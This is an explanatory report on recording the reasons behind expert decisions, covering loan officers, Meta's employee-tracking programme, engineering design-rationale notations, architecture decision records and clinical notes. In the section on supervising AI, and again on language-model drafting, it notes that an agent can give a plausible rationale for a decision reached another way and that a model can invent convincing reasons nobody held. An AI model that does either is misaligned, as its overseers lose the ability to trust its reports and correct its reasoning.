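# Recording the reasons behind experts' decisions at work to train and supervise AI

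## What a recorded reason is, and why AI developers want one

Experts such as doctors, engineers and lenders usually record what they decided, but much less often why. Researchers have tried for decades to collect the reasons, mostly so that colleagues and successors could understand past work. AI developers now want them too, both to train models and to check the work of *agents*, which are AI systems that take actions over several steps, such as approving a claim or changing code. It is far from clear that anyone can record reasons reliably, because people do not always know why they made a decision, and those who expect their reasons to be checked may write whatever will pass.

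In an invented example, a bakery owner asks a bank for a $40,000 loan. The bank's software scores the bakery's credit history at 588, below the cut-off of 620, and rejects the application. A credit officer reads the file and approves the loan anyway. The new row in the bank's database contains the applicant's number, the date, the amount, the score, the software's rejection and the officer's approval.

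Nearly everything the officer thought about is missing from that row. The bakery had missed four payments after a flood closed it, and its bank statements showed that sales had since returned to their old level. She considered lending $25,000 instead, but that would not have paid for the oven the owner needed. She also considered asking for a guarantor and decided it would take too long. She was worried that a third of the bakery's sales went to one hotel, whose contract would end in the spring. A colleague who finds the row two years later can see that an officer went against the software, but the row gives neither the colleague nor a model trained on it any of her reasoning.

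A *rationale* is the reasons a person or an AI gives for a decision, together with the alternatives rejected. A *rationale record* is a stored rationale linked to the decision, the date and the facts known at the time. Without those links, a loan officer's note that a bakery's "sales have recovered" is little help, because a reader cannot tell which loan it concerns or which months of statements she had seen. The date matters because an officer who writes her note after the bakery has defaulted or repaid knows something she did not know when she decided.

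### Complete, faithful and sound

Calling a rationale record "good" can mean several things. A record is *complete* if it contains everything the officer knowingly weighed: her reasons, the alternatives she rejected, her doubts and the facts she relied on. A rationale is *faithful* if it states what actually produced the decision. It is *sound* if it would justify the decision, whether or not it produced that decision.

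Suppose the officer writes that she approved the loan because sales had recovered. Sales did recover, and a second officer who reads the file agrees that this justifies the loan. But the first officer has bought her bread there for years and likes the owner. She decided before she opened the statements, and she would have approved the loan on much weaker ones. Her rationale is sound but not faithful. She may believe that the statements persuaded her, in which case she has given a *post-hoc rationalization*, a rationale constructed after the decision and presented, often sincerely, as its cause.

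Now suppose the statements did persuade her, but she misread them. She counted the insurer's March payout for the flood damage as sales, and without it sales are still a third below their old level. Her note is faithful, because it states exactly what produced the decision, but it is not sound, because that reason does not justify the loan. A reviewer can still find the mistake, correct it, and look for it in her other loans. That isn't possible with the note that cited recovered sales and hid her liking for the owner, because it doesn't show the reasoning that needs correcting.

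A complete record can still lack either of the other properties. The officer could write down every consideration she was aware of, including the hotel contract, and the record would still be unfaithful if her liking for the owner influenced her without her noticing. A faithful record can also be incomplete, as when she writes one sentence about sales and leaves out the hotel.

The three properties also differ in how hard they are to check. A second officer with the same file can judge whether a rationale is sound. Completeness is harder to check, because an empty box on a form is easy to spot but nothing on the page shows that the officer left out a doubt. Rereading the note can't establish whether it is faithful. A checker needs evidence about what the officer would have done had the facts been different, such as how she treats bakeries with similar statements whose owners she has never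 met. The outcome of the loan doesn't help much either, because the bakery may repay it whichever of these notes is in the file.

### Why decisions alone leave the rule open

A bank that wanted software to lend as this officer does could train a model on her past decisions, but those decisions fit more than one rule. Here are six applicants who all scored below 620, with the officer's decisions on the first five.

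| Loan | Cause of the missed payments | Years as a customer | Officer's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the bakery) | Flood, now over | 12 | Approved |
| 2 | Regular overspending | 2 | Rejected |
| 3 | Illness, now over | 9 | Approved |
| 4 | Regular overspending | 1 | Rejected |
| 5 | Roadworks, now over | 15 | Approved |
| 6 | Fire, now over | 1 | Not yet made |

One rule that gives the right answer on all five past loans is to approve a loan when a single event, now over, caused the missed payments. Another is to approve a loan when the applicant has been a customer for at least five years. The sixth loan would be approved under the first rule but rejected under the second.

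Other rules also fit the five past loans. If two yes-or-no facts describe each applicant (was there a single event, and is this a long-standing customer?), there are four types of applicant. A rule has to approve or reject each type, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible rules. The past loans cover only two of the four types, which leaves 2² = 4 rules that fit: the two above, a rule that requires both facts, and a rule that accepts either. In general, k yes-or-no facts give 2ᵏ types of applicant, and if past decisions cover m of those types, the number of rules that fit is 2 raised to the power (2ᵏ − m). With ten facts and 500 types covered, 2⁵²⁴ rules fit. Training methods that favour simple rules greatly reduce this number, but they do not help with loan 6, since the event rule and the customer rule are equally simple. More data may not help either, because all four rules would still fit after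 a thousand more loans to long-standing customers who had floods.

In practice the problem can be worse. A bank's database will probably show how long someone has been a customer, while the flood appears only in a letter in the file. A model trained only on the database could find the customer rule but not the event rule.

A recorded reason narrows the choice of rules. If the officer wrote that the flood caused the missed payments and is now over, her reason excludes the rule that looks only at years as a customer. But she may also require a long-standing customer, so the decision on loan 6 remains uncertain. If she added that she would have done the same for a new customer, that excludes this requirement too, and both remaining rules approve loan 6.

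All of this assumes that the loan officer's note is faithful, meaning that it gives the reasons she actually acted on. If she decides by how long she has known the customer but writes about floods, a model trained on her notes will learn a rule that she does not follow. That is a problem if the developer wants to predict her decisions, because this requires her actual reasons, including the bad ones. But a developer who wants a model to make good loans might do better with sound reasons that she never acted on.

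Recorded reasons can also help people supervise AI. Suppose the bank hands its lending to an agent, which approves the bakery's loan, as the officer did. A supervisor who compares only the decisions sees agreement. But if the agent's rationale cites twelve years as a customer and the officer's cites the flood, the supervisor is warned, before loan 6 arrives, that the two may decide it differently. This comparison depends on both rationales being faithful, and an agent can produce a plausible rationale for a decision it reached in some other way. Even so, companies have begun to log what an agent or employee saw, did and gave as the reason. These logs are called *decision traces*, and vendors link them into "context graphs".

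### Meta's recording of its employees

Developers short of data on how people work have mostly collected records of activity, which are the easiest to get. In April 2026 Meta began to record how its American staff use their computers. *Meta will start tracking employees' screens and keystrokes to train AI tools* (Roytburg, 2026), an article in Fortune, reported that the software captured mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and some screenshots on a list of work apps and websites. Meta's models were poor at basic operations such as choosing from dropdown menus. A memo told employees that they could help just by doing their daily work, and they did not have to explain any of it.

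The programme was called the Model Capability Initiative (MCI), and its purpose went beyond menus. According to Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data*, Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, wrote of a future in which agents "primarily do the work" while employees direct and review them. When an employee asked how to opt out, Bosworth replied that this was not possible on a work laptop. Meta said it would not use the data in performance reviews. In the same week it confirmed it would lay off about 8,000 people, a tenth of its workforce.

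Platformer also recalls a 2024 interview that explains the demand for such recordings. Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data-labelling company Scale AI and now leads Meta's superintelligence lab, said that a lack of data was the biggest obstacle for many capabilities, and that no pool of valuable data for agents was readily available. Roytburg mentions reports that OpenAI also sought work data, by asking contractors to upload real presentations and spreadsheets from their previous jobs with confidential material removed. Like the bank's database row, a finished spreadsheet shows only the result of the work.

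Staff objected almost at once. On 12 May, employees left flyers in meeting rooms and on vending machines at several American offices (Paul, 2026, *Exclusive-Meta employees protest against mouse tracking tech at US offices*, Reuters). They used the flyers to ask colleagues whether they wanted to work at the "Employee Data Extraction Factory" and to direct them to a petition.

At the end of May, Paul and Sterling, also of Reuters, reported that the recording went further than Meta had first described. Internal documents they saw showed that MCI drew on more than 200 apps and websites and captured the contents of emails and direct messages sent to American staff, including those from colleagues abroad. A Meta spokesperson said that the focus was on how people interact with computers, not on what is on their screens. One employee who analysed the log files found that MCI also had access to code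 changes, web addresses and anything that staff copied and pasted. She wrote that so much data could yield "a complete behavioral model of how a knowledge worker does their job". Meta called her conclusions "fundamentally inaccurate" but would not answer questions about her specific claims.

Meta then let employees pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time and apply for exemptions, according to a memo covered in RTÉ's *Meta scales back plan for internal mouse-tracking tech, citing staff concerns*. The Next Web's *Meta will let employees stop being tracked* reported that by then the petition had more than 1,500 signatures, and that the memo gave no criteria for granting an exemption.

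On 22 June Meta announced that it was pausing the programme after an employee reported that everyone at the company could access the recorded data. Reuters' *Meta to pause internal mouse-tracking tech while examining data security issues* (2026) reported that colleagues could have read, among other things, full prompts and transcriptions, private conversations, and data on people's performance. Meta said it had no indication that employees had accessed the data improperly. Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) reported that the programme was still suspended in mid-September, though Meta had not cancelled it. The petition had passed 1,800 signatures, and Meta indicated that taking part would be optional if the recording resumed. Meta has not said whether it trained any model on the data.

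If the credit officer had worked under a system like MCI, the log would show that she opened the bakery's file, scrolled through the statements, spent a while on the page for March and typed an approval. If she never opened the page that gives the owner's years as a customer, and did not know the owner, that fact is very unlikely to have influenced her. But if she did open the page, the log would not show whether she gave that fact any weight, and her clicks on the five past loans could be the same under either rule. The employee who analysed MCI's logs may well be right that such data could teach an AI which option to choose from a menu and what to do next. But the AI would be learning what people do, which can leave it unclear why they do it. Such a recording captures reasons only when someone happens to type them, such as in a message to a colleague or in a prompt that tells an AI assistant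 what the task is for.

### The pressure to work where AI can read

Conversation is therefore the more promising material, and some employers have begun moving more of it to places where AI systems can read it. *River*, an agent at the e-commerce company Shopify, works inside Slack, the workplace chat service. Shopify reports that 5,938 employees worked with River across 4,450 channels in 30 days, and that it wrote about one in eight of the code changes merged in a week. In *Learning on the Shop floor*, Willison (2026) quotes Shopify's chief executive, Tobias Lütke, as saying that River declines direct messages and suggests a public channel instead. Every conversation is then searchable, and colleagues can join in. Lütke says that more than 100 people follow his own channel with River, where they add context and help with reviews.

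Other companies encourage staff to post where AI agents can read. Anthropic's *Turning conversation into knowledge*, which describes how Slack works with agents, recommends keeping non-sensitive projects and question-and-answer channels public, and calls a private channel "a blind spot" for agents. The software company Zapier encourages its staff to use public channels by default, according to UC Today, a trade publication. UC Today compares the effect with that of monitoring software, for which British employers must first carry out an impact assessment. Employees under a public-by-default policy choose where to post, but a growing share of their conversation becomes visible to systems that they did not choose and mostly cannot audit. The Irish Times' *Do we really want to make everything we do at work* (November 2026) describes staff as increasingly under pressure to communicate in ways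 that AI can harvest.

A public channel will probably record more reasons than a log of keystrokes, because colleagues ask each other why, but it will miss some kinds of reasons more than others. Anthropic concedes that, sensitive material aside, people move work into direct messages mainly because they dislike others seeing it unfinished. An officer who is partway through work on the hotel contract may still be worried about it and prefer to ask one trusted colleague in private. Some of Meta's staff feared that their data would help to build their replacements, and a worker with that fear has a motive to withhold expertise as well as doubts.

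Suppose the officer does post in a channel her colleagues can read: "Going against the score on the bakery, sales are back to where they were before the flood." A colleague asks about the hotel, and she answers. The bank now has her dated reason and her colleague's question in writing, which is more than its database held. To turn the thread into a rationale record, someone would still have to link it to the loan and the statements she had read, and ask her about the smaller loan and the guarantor, which nobody in the channel mentioned.

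## Recording the reasons for engineering designs

Engineers have been trying to turn conversations like that one into usable records since about 1970. They do this because someone who wants to change part of an engine or a program needs to know why it was designed that way, and the colleague who designed it may have left. Researchers call the reasons behind a design its *design rationale*. They have invented notations for recording it and software for drawing the notations, but they have tested much less often whether the resulting records are useful.

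### One choice in two notations

The oldest of these notations is the Issue-Based Information System (IBIS), which Werner Kunz and Horst Rittel published in 1970. Rittel had come to believe that design problems have better and worse answers but no right ones, and that the people affected judge those answers by different values. Branham, Harrison and McCrickard write in *Making Design Rationale Matter* that Rittel wanted IBIS to bring more people into the argument over a plan and make that argument more open.

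An IBIS record has three main parts. An *issue* is a question the designers have to settle, a *position* is a possible answer, and an *argument* supports or opposes a position. Suppose three engineers are designing a bicycle lamp. One of them asks how to power it, which opens an issue. Each proposal becomes a position under that issue, and each reason becomes an argument under its position. An argument can also raise a new issue, as the remark about rain does here:

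- Issue: How should we power the lamp?
  - Position: a built-in rechargeable battery
    - Argument for: it keeps the lamp small
    - Argument against: if the rider forgets to charge it, there is no light
  - Position: two AA cells
    - Argument for: any corner shop sells them
    - Argument against: rain will get in through the battery door
      - Issue: How could we seal the door?
        - Position: a rubber gasket
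  - Position: a dynamo in the wheel hub

The engineers choose the AA cells and the gasket. Their record follows the discussion as it happened, including one engineer's suggestion of a dynamo, which the others ignored.

Allan MacLean and three colleagues published the main alternative in 1991. They named it QOC, for *questions, options and criteria*. Someone using QOC writes down the question, lists the options, lists the qualities that a good answer should have, and then marks how each option does on each quality. MacLean and colleagues drew the result as a diagram, but a table holds the same information. This is what a fourth engineer might produce a week after the meeting:

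| Criterion | Rechargeable battery | AA cells and gasket | Hub dynamo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the lamp small | + | − | + |
| Works if the rider forgets to charge it | − | + | + |
| Keeps out the rain | + | + | + |
| Fits any bicycle | + | + | − |

The table is easier to use than the notes. A reader can quickly see that the AA cells require a bigger lamp and why the dynamo would have been a poor choice. But only three of the twelve marks come from what the three engineers said. The fourth engineer worked out the rest, including the entire bottom row. Nobody rejected the hub dynamo because it will not fit every bicycle, though that would have been a sound reason. A reader of a QOC table written afterwards can't tell which reasons people actually had and which they only could have had.

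IBIS avoids this problem, but it records what people say to each other in meetings, where they are usually trying to persuade someone. An engineer who wants AA cells because she has already designed a battery door may argue instead that corner shops sell them. The notes would then record the discussion accurately but omit her real reason.

Designers can also fill in a QOC table while they are still deciding. According to *Assessing the usability and efficiency of design rationale* (1997), MacLean and colleagues thought this would help designers reason better. The paper also cites a study by Jorgensen and Aboulafia in which students found QOC very useful for organising and documenting their work, but less useful for communication and reflection.

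### The capture problem

Both notations are easy to read but surprisingly hard to write. In *Hypermedia Support for Argumentation-Based Rationale*, Buckingham Shum, Selvin and colleagues (2005) use the term "capture problem" for the difficulty of recording good reasons without disrupting the work. In an earlier study, one of them found that software designers learning QOC on paper had to handle four mental tasks at once.

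Suppose one of the lamp engineers says, "I'd go with AAs, you can get them anywhere, as long as the door doesn't leak." The note-taker must first *unbundle* the sentence into its three ideas, then *classify* each one. The AA cells are a position and their availability is an argument, but the leak could be either an argument against the cells or a new issue. The note-taker then has to *name* each idea in a few words that will still make sense in two years, and finally *structure* the record by linking the new ideas to the old ones. By the time the note-taker finishes, the others have moved on to discussing the switch.

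Buckingham Shum and colleagues are not surprised that using the notation feels like extra work, because it is meant to make people think harder about how their ideas fit together. But someone has to do that work. A team that avoided it by filming every meeting would end up with an archive that nobody could search for reasons, much like Meta's recordings of its employees' screens.

The person who records the reasons also gains very little from doing so. Jonathan Grudin, who studied why software for groups so often fails, pointed out that such systems run into trouble when one person does the work and another gets the benefit. If an engineer spends twenty minutes tidying the lamp notes, the benefit goes to whoever redesigns the battery door four years later, who may be a stranger, or to nobody if the door is never redesigned. Buckingham Shum and colleagues conclude that a record has to be immediately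 useful to the people who make it.

Designers may also never have a convenient time to write down their reasons. Horner and Atwood, in *Design Rationale* (2006), point out that designers doing routine work see no need to explain their decisions, while those facing something new put all their energy into the problem. If they wait until later to write, they forget what they considered. Many of the reasons come up in informal conversations where nobody takes notes. Designers also know things they cannot put into words, and they leave out some reasons on purpose, for example because they fear liability.

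One response is to have a specialist write the record. In the late 1980s Jeff Conklin and Michael Begeman built gIBIS, a program that displays IBIS records as a graph. Conklin and others then turned the idea into QuestMap, a commercial product that a few companies used heavily but that did not survive in the market. Its successor, *Compendium*, relies on a trained facilitator who maps the discussion on a shared screen while the others talk. People in the meeting can see whether the facilitator has understood them and correct the map if not. Buckingham Shum and colleagues, who developed Compendium, say that after a while people become unhappy when their contributions do not go on the map.

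This answers Grudin's objection fairly well, because the people in the meeting benefit from the map immediately. But training takes two days, not everyone who attends goes on to use the method, and a contentious meeting may need an expert. Buckingham Shum and colleagues reported over 100 projects in ten years, but they acknowledged that the field evidence was often anecdotal and came from practitioners with no interest in writing research papers.

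### What people found when they tested the records

In the best-known early trial, a software team at the computer manufacturer NCR used IBIS on a commercial project. Conklin and K. C. Burgess Yakemovic reported in 1991 that the method helped the team in its meetings and brought up questions it had overlooked. No comparable team worked without IBIS, so it is hard to say how much the notation helped and how much the team benefited from having someone closely track its unanswered questions. Conklin had also helped invent the gIBIS software, and was later a co-author when Buckingham Shum and colleagues described its success in industry as "limited".

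In a study Laurent Karsenty published in 1996, six designers tried to understand an earlier design they had not worked on, using rationale documents written to explain the reasons behind it. About half of the 168 questions they asked were about those reasons, and the documents answered 41% of that half.

Some gaps in a design record are easier to prevent than others. Horner and Atwood distinguish between what designers never considered and what they considered but did not record. If the lamp engineers had discussed the weight of the AA cells and nobody wrote it down, a better notation or a more diligent note-taker would have helped. If they never thought about weight, there was no reasoning to record. A reader can't tell these two cases apart when the record is blank, which is a good reason to note that a question did not come up.

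By contrast, James Herbsleb and Eiji Kuwana had found in 1993 that designers seldom asked about the rationale for a decision. They analysed the questions that designers asked each other in real meetings at three organisations, and most concerned what the software was supposed to do. This seems to suggest that there is little demand for recorded reasons.

The two findings can both be right, because the people asking were in different positions. The designers in the meetings were working on their own projects and would have known many of the reasons already, whereas Karsenty's designers were outsiders. An AI model that learns from a company's records is also an outsider, and it cannot ask a colleague. Its developers should probably expect its needs to resemble those of Karsenty's designers, although six people is a small sample.

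Studies like these are unusual. Burge wrote in *Design rationale* (2008) that many rationale research projects, perhaps most, had received little or no empirical evaluation. Branham and colleagues complain that researchers put more effort into building new systems than into testing them, and run most of their tests in laboratories.

### What architects leave out

In *A Survey of Architecture Design Rationale*, Tang, Ali Babar and colleagues (2008) asked practising software architects, who choose the overall structure of a program, how often they used each of nine kinds of reason in making decisions and how often they documented it. The researchers sent invitations to their contacts and former students, who forwarded them to others, and analysed 81 complete responses from people with an average of 17 years in the industry. The table gives the percentage who chose one of the top two points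 on a five-point scale, for six of the nine kinds of reason.

| Kind of reason | Often use it | Often document it |
|---|---|---|
| Constraints on the design | 87.6% | 82.7% |
| Assumptions | 64.1% | 79.0% |
| Benefits of the design | 85.3% | 69.1% |
| Trade-offs between alternatives | 64.2% | 49.4% |
| Certainty that the design would work | 85.2% | 46.9% |
| Weaknesses of the design | 55.6% | 35.8% |

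Architects recorded weaknesses least often of the nine items. Tang and colleagues suspect that this is because architects tend to present good news. That may be part of the explanation, but architects also said they thought about weaknesses less often than anything else on the list (first column), so they probably had less to write down. Certainty showed the biggest drop between thinking and writing. Most architects often asked themselves how sure they were that a design would work, but fewer than half often recorded the answer. Someone who learned from these documents would find out what the architects chose and what constrained them, but not how confident they were.

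The architects were little better at documenting the alternatives they had rejected. Of the 81 architects, 35 said they often did so, and 29 said they seldom or never did. When the researchers asked why they did not document their reasons, 49 blamed a lack of time or budget and 34 a lack of standards. Only eight thought documenting reasons was not useful. Respondents also added reasons of their own, including a fear of a long cycle of design review, so at least some architects had noticed that a written reason gives colleagues something to object to.

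The architects in the survey were describing their own habits, and Tang and colleagues did not check any of the documents. People who care about rationale may also have been more willing to answer 40 questions about it. Both problems would probably make the figures too high. The order of the rows is more believable than the percentages, since architects have no obvious reason to exaggerate about constraints but be modest about weaknesses.

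### DRed at Rolls-Royce

Researchers at Cambridge University and the aerospace company Rolls-Royce developed the most successful of these systems, *DRed* (the Design Rationale editor), in the early 2000s. It derives from IBIS, with "answers" in place of positions. Shelley reported in *Colouring the path to design success*, an article in the engineering magazine Eureka, that Rolls-Royce had rolled DRed out to 600 designers in Britain, Germany and Canada and required it for all design reviews. The training took two and a half hours.

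A designer using DRed draws a chart of boxes and arrows. She types an issue into a box, adds boxes for possible answers, and links each answer to arguments for and against it. New issues and answers are amber, and she turns them green when she accepts them or red when she rejects them. Abandoned ideas go grey but stay on the chart. When a chart gets too big, she can connect it to another through a "tunnel", an icon that opens the linked chart at the right place. Rob Bracewell, who led the work, admitted the charts could look messy but said each replaced about ten pages of a designer's notebook.

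Several things may explain why Rolls-Royce took up DRed when other companies had ignored similar tools. It had only a few kinds of box, which a designer could learn in a morning. The colours helped her while she worked, because an amber box reminded her that she had not yet settled something. The company was also already asking its designers for reasons. Before DRed, they wrote a *Design Definition Report* at the end of a task, setting out the problem, the alternatives and the solution. A chart was much less of an imposition on designers who had to write a report anyway, because they could do much of that work in DRed during the task. The researchers also had the idea of extracting the final report from the chart automatically.

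Designers also had to draw a chart before they could hold a design review. This requirement solves Grudin's problem by management order, but it makes the 600 users weak evidence that designers thought DRed was worth the effort. Questionnaires and telephone interviews did suggest that they found it easy to use. The number who kept using it for work that nobody was going to review would be more informative.

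The Cambridge team's own evaluations are small. Aurisicchio, Bracewell and Wallace (2006), in *Evaluation of DRed a way of capturing and structuring engineering processes*, examined 19 folders of charts by seven designers. They compared four of the folders with four of the old reports, converted into charts so that the same things could be counted in both. The DRed folders had about two answers per issue, compared with 1.5 in the reports, and two arguments per answer, compared with one.

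That is encouraging, since the architects in Tang's survey often failed to document rejected alternatives. But the researchers had selected the DRed folders for their detail and accuracy, so they were comparing some of the best charts with reports on different projects. The count also doesn't show when anyone thought of the arguments. An empty space beneath an answer can prompt a designer to think of another argument, and she may well do so after she has made up her mind. Even in these charts, about one link in ten ran directly from one answer to another, leaving out the question that connected them. The researchers thought that some designers might have been trying to save time.

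A second study, *Evaluation of How DRed Design Rationale Is Interpreted* (Aurisicchio, Gourtovaia and colleagues, 2007), tested whether the charts were easier to read. Eleven trainee engineers answered four questions about four past designs. For each question, one group had the original text report and the other had the same information as a DRed chart, and the groups swapped formats after each question. On the first question, which asked for all the issues that the designers of a part had dealt with (there were 13), the trainees with the chart gave answers that were 40% more complete. The researchers could draw no definite conclusion from the other three questions, which had between two and four things to find. They also measured how much of what the trainees wrote was correct, but did not report the results, saying that they needed further research to interpret them.

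The trainees had used DRed very little before the experiment, and someone with little experience of it had drawn the charts, so the study may underestimate how much the format helps. A chart seems to help people find things when the answer is scattered around a document. Neither study measured how long designers spent on the charts, whether later designers made better decisions because of them, or whether the arguments on a chart were the real reasons for the choice.

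Shelley's article makes the bolder claim that DRed stops people from rewriting with hindsight how they reached a decision. If true, this would answer one of the main worries about rationale records. But DRed users can change any box's status or convert it to any other type, so the claim is hard to accept without a log of who changed what and when. Keeping the rejected answers on the chart does make it harder to pretend that nobody thought of them.

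### Documents that describe a tidier process

David Parnas and Paul Clements rejected the assumption made so far, that a document about a design should describe how the designers actually reached it. In *A Rational Design Process: How and Why to Fake It* (1986), they argued that no software team deduces a design from its requirements, because customers do not know exactly what they want, important details emerge only during the work, and people make mistakes and bring favourite ideas from earlier projects. They nevertheless advised teams to write the documents that an ideal process would have produced, and to correct them whenever the design changed.

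Their reason was that the reader of a design document wants to understand the program and doesn't need to relive the project's false starts. Parnas and Clements compared this to mathematics, where a published proof is usually much neater than the path by which the mathematician found it, and is better for it. They still recommended that teams record the alternatives they had rejected and why.

This is good advice for maintaining software, and most engineers would rather inherit the tidy document than an accurate history of the design. In the terms used earlier, Parnas and Clements were asking for sound rationales and were willing to give up some faithfulness to get them. A document that follows their advice is good evidence about the design but poor evidence about what its designers were thinking, because its writers have deliberately removed the guesses, the reversals and the favourite ideas.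 A model trained on a thousand such documents will learn how engineers justify a finished design, but not how they arrive at one. An investigator who wants to know why a team overlooked a fault will find the same information missing.

Authors could help readers by saying which kind of document they are writing. For example, the QOC table for the lamp would not mislead readers if its heading were "reasons for choosing AA cells, worked out after the meeting".

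### Decision records and language models

Software teams now often use the *architecture decision record*, which is much simpler than IBIS. The programmer Michael Nygard proposed it in 2011. Each record is a text file of a page or two about one decision, with a title, a status (such as proposed or accepted), the context, the decision and its consequences. Nygard asked writers to include the bad consequences as well as the good. If the team later changes its mind, it writes a new record and marks the old one as superseded. Some later templates add a list of the options considered.

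Architecture decision records avoid much of the capture problem because the author writes ordinary sentences and does not have to classify or link anything. Teams usually keep the files with the program's code, in a system that stores every version with its date and author. A reader can therefore see whether someone edited a reason after the decision turned out badly, which makes these records better evidence than a DRed chart without a log. They are close to full rationale records, because they keep the decision, its date and the known facts in one place. But a programmer can still write the file after finishing the code, and the date will show only when she wrote it.

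A language model can save people from writing the file by extracting reasons from the messages, minutes and code changes that a team already produces. Dhaouadi, Oakes and Famelis (2025) tried this on part of the Linux operating system in *Automated Extraction and Analysis of Developer's Rationale in Open Source Software*. They used language models to find sentences that stated decisions and reasons in developers' descriptions of their code changes, then looked for conflicts between them. This suits Linux because its developers explain their changes in writing, but there would be much less to extract from a team that makes its decisions in conversation.

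A model can also draft reasons for a decision, whether or not anyone wrote them down. In *Using LLMs in Generating Design Rationale for Software Architecture Decisions*, Zhou and colleagues (2025) collected 100 architecture problems from two websites where programmers discuss their work. They asked five language models for the reasoning behind the decisions and compared the answers with human experts' reasons. The models produced between 63% and 72% of the experts' arguments, depending on the prompting method. Only about 27% of the models' arguments were among those the experts gave.

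Whether 27% is a bad result depends on how the arguments will be used. Zhou and colleagues judged that around two-thirds of the additional arguments were helpful and that only 2% or 3% were potentially misleading. Such arguments would be useful to an architect who is still making a decision. But if someone wants to know why a team chose its database, a helpful argument that nobody on the team considered is a convincing false record of the team's reasons. Newer models may well match more of the experts' arguments, and they may also get better at inventing good reasons, which would make false entries harder to spot.

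For example, a model that had only the lamp's finished drawings could easily write that the engineers rejected a hub dynamo because it would not fit every bicycle, which is the same wrong reason that the fourth engineer's table implied. A firm that used a model to record reasons could require it to attach the message or minute in which someone gave each reason, and to write "no reason recorded" when it finds none. The dynamo entry would then read "no reason recorded", and the firm might still be able to ask one of the three engineers.

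## Reasons written in medical records

Doctors have much less freedom than engineers to leave out their reasons. They write a note almost every time they see a patient, and the usual format includes a place for what they think is wrong and why. Medicine is probably the largest field in which experts must write down their reasons, and its records show who wrote each note and when. If people could record their reasons reliably without a special notation or a trained facilitator, one would expect to see it in medicine.

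### The parts of a clinical note

Most notes follow an order called SOAP, which stands for *subjective, objective, assessment and plan*. StatPearls (2024), an online medical reference, credits it to Larry Weed, who proposed it almost 50 years ago. Suppose a 67-year-old woman arrives at a hospital short of breath. Under "subjective", the doctor writes what she tells him: her breathing has been getting worse for three days, and she had a heart attack two years ago. Under "objective", he records what he and his colleagues measured or saw, such as her temperature, her bulging neck veins and her chest X-ray. His assessment is that she has heart failure and probably not pneumonia. The plan is a drug to remove the extra fluid and a scan of her heart.

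Doctors record their reasoning in the last two parts of a SOAP note, the assessment and the plan, and teachers read those parts to judge a young doctor's thinking. Some clinicians now move them to the top of the note. The University of Washington's *Outpatient SOAP Notes*, a guide for students, explains that software automatically adds so much information to notes that readers may otherwise miss the assessment and plan.

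A good medical note has nearly everything a rationale record needs, including a rejected alternative. But the doctor is writing for insurers, lawyers and patients as well as colleagues, and this can distort the reasons he records. American insurers pay partly based on how complicated the case appears in the note, so he has a motive to mention every condition he considered. A lawyer may read the note if the patient sues, so the doctor also has a motive to write that he thought about a blood clot in the lung, even if he did so only briefly. The patient can read it too, so he may leave out a suspicion that would offend her.

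There is some evidence that clinicians write with these readers in mind. *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* (2026) found that clinicians whose cases needed more complex reasoning, and whose notes faced more scrutiny over billing and legal risk, put more effort into rewriting AI drafts. They corrected errors and restored missing details, but they also reworded the text to fit the norms of their specialty. A reader therefore can't assume that a diagnosis is in the note because it affected the decision, although these edits don't show that the reasons clinicians wrote were false.

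### Copied reasons

Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia (2022), in *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record*, analysed 104 million medical notes and found that 50.1% of the words duplicated earlier documentation. About half of the duplicated text came from the same author's earlier notes and half from notes by other people.

Grattan, Florig and colleagues (2026), in *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste*, studied how this affects the assessment and plan in an American intensive care unit where the hospital's software stores the origin of every character in a note. Between 2017 and 2022, the copied share of the text in notes by residents (doctors in specialist training) rose from 42% to 56%, while the share they typed or dictated fell from 18% to 9%. The rest came from templates. The researchers also compared 173 of the residents' notes from 2022 with test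 results, drug records and orders. Every assessment and plan contained copied text, and 46% contained copied text written by someone else.

The study found 521 errors in the copied text, 86% of them in the assessment and plan. In one note, a resident wrote that a patient's oxygen reading had improved and the team was stopping a heart drug. But the reading had fallen since someone first wrote those words, and the team had restarted the drug. A later reader would find, under that day's date, a plausible reason for a decision the team had already reversed.

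The error total makes copying look worse than it probably is. Most of the errors (61%) were omissions, such as an antibiotic missing from the plan, which a resident who typed the whole note could also have left out. Only out-of-date statements, 11% of the errors, became more common as the share of copied text rose. One person did all the checking, in one unit. A doctor may also copy yesterday's reason because it is still his reason, but the copy doesn't show whether he thought about it again. If a colleague wrote it, he may never have thought about it at all.

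The software's log of where each character came from could partly solve this problem. A hospital that wanted to study its doctors' reasoning could use the log to filter out copied and templated text. The remaining text, which the doctors entered themselves, would be about a tenth of the residents' notes, but it may be the most informative part.

### Grading the reasoning in a note

Medical schools want trainees to explain their thinking, so educators have written rubrics for grading these explanations, much as AI developers now do for models' answers. *Development of a Clinical Reasoning Documentation Assessment Tool* (Schaye, Miller and colleagues, 2021) presents one of the most fully specified, the *Revised-IDEA* tool, which awards up to ten points in four domains. Here is how it would score an invented assessment of the breathless patient.

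| Domain | What earns points | The doctor's words | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretive summary (0–4) | One point each for risk factors, main complaint, time course, and medical terms that sum up the findings | "67-year-old woman with a previous heart attack, three days of worsening breathlessness and signs of fluid overload" | 4 |
| Differential diagnosis (0–2) | Naming the possible diagnoses and ranking them | "Heart failure most likely, pneumonia less likely" | 2 |
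| Explanation of the lead diagnosis (0–2) | One point for one objective finding, two for more | "Neck veins are raised and the X-ray shows fluid" | 2 |
| Alternative diagnosis explained (0–2) | The same, for at least one alternative | "Temperature and white cell count are normal" | 2 |

This note gets full marks. A colleague who wrote "Breathlessness, probably cardiac, start diuretic" would get two points, one for the complaint and one for a differential diagnosis that names only a category of disease. He may have thought just as carefully about pneumonia, but nobody can tell from his note.

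Schaye and colleagues applied the tool to 252 admission notes by 30 trainees in New York. The trainees summarised well, averaging 3.37 points out of 4. They were much worse at explaining, averaging 0.88 out of 2 for the lead diagnosis and 0.49 out of 2 for an alternative. Like the software architects in Tang's survey, they often left out why they had rejected the alternatives.

Just over half of the notes (53%) scored at least 6, which the researchers called high quality. That percentage depends heavily on how they chose the cut-off. Four physicians stated the lowest and highest pass marks and failure rates they would accept, and the researchers combined these answers with the actual scores. The physicians had therefore partly chosen the failure rate in advance. The cut-off also allows a note to count as high-quality reasoning without giving a single reason for the diagnosis, because a perfect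 summary earns 4 points and a ranked list of diagnoses earns 2.

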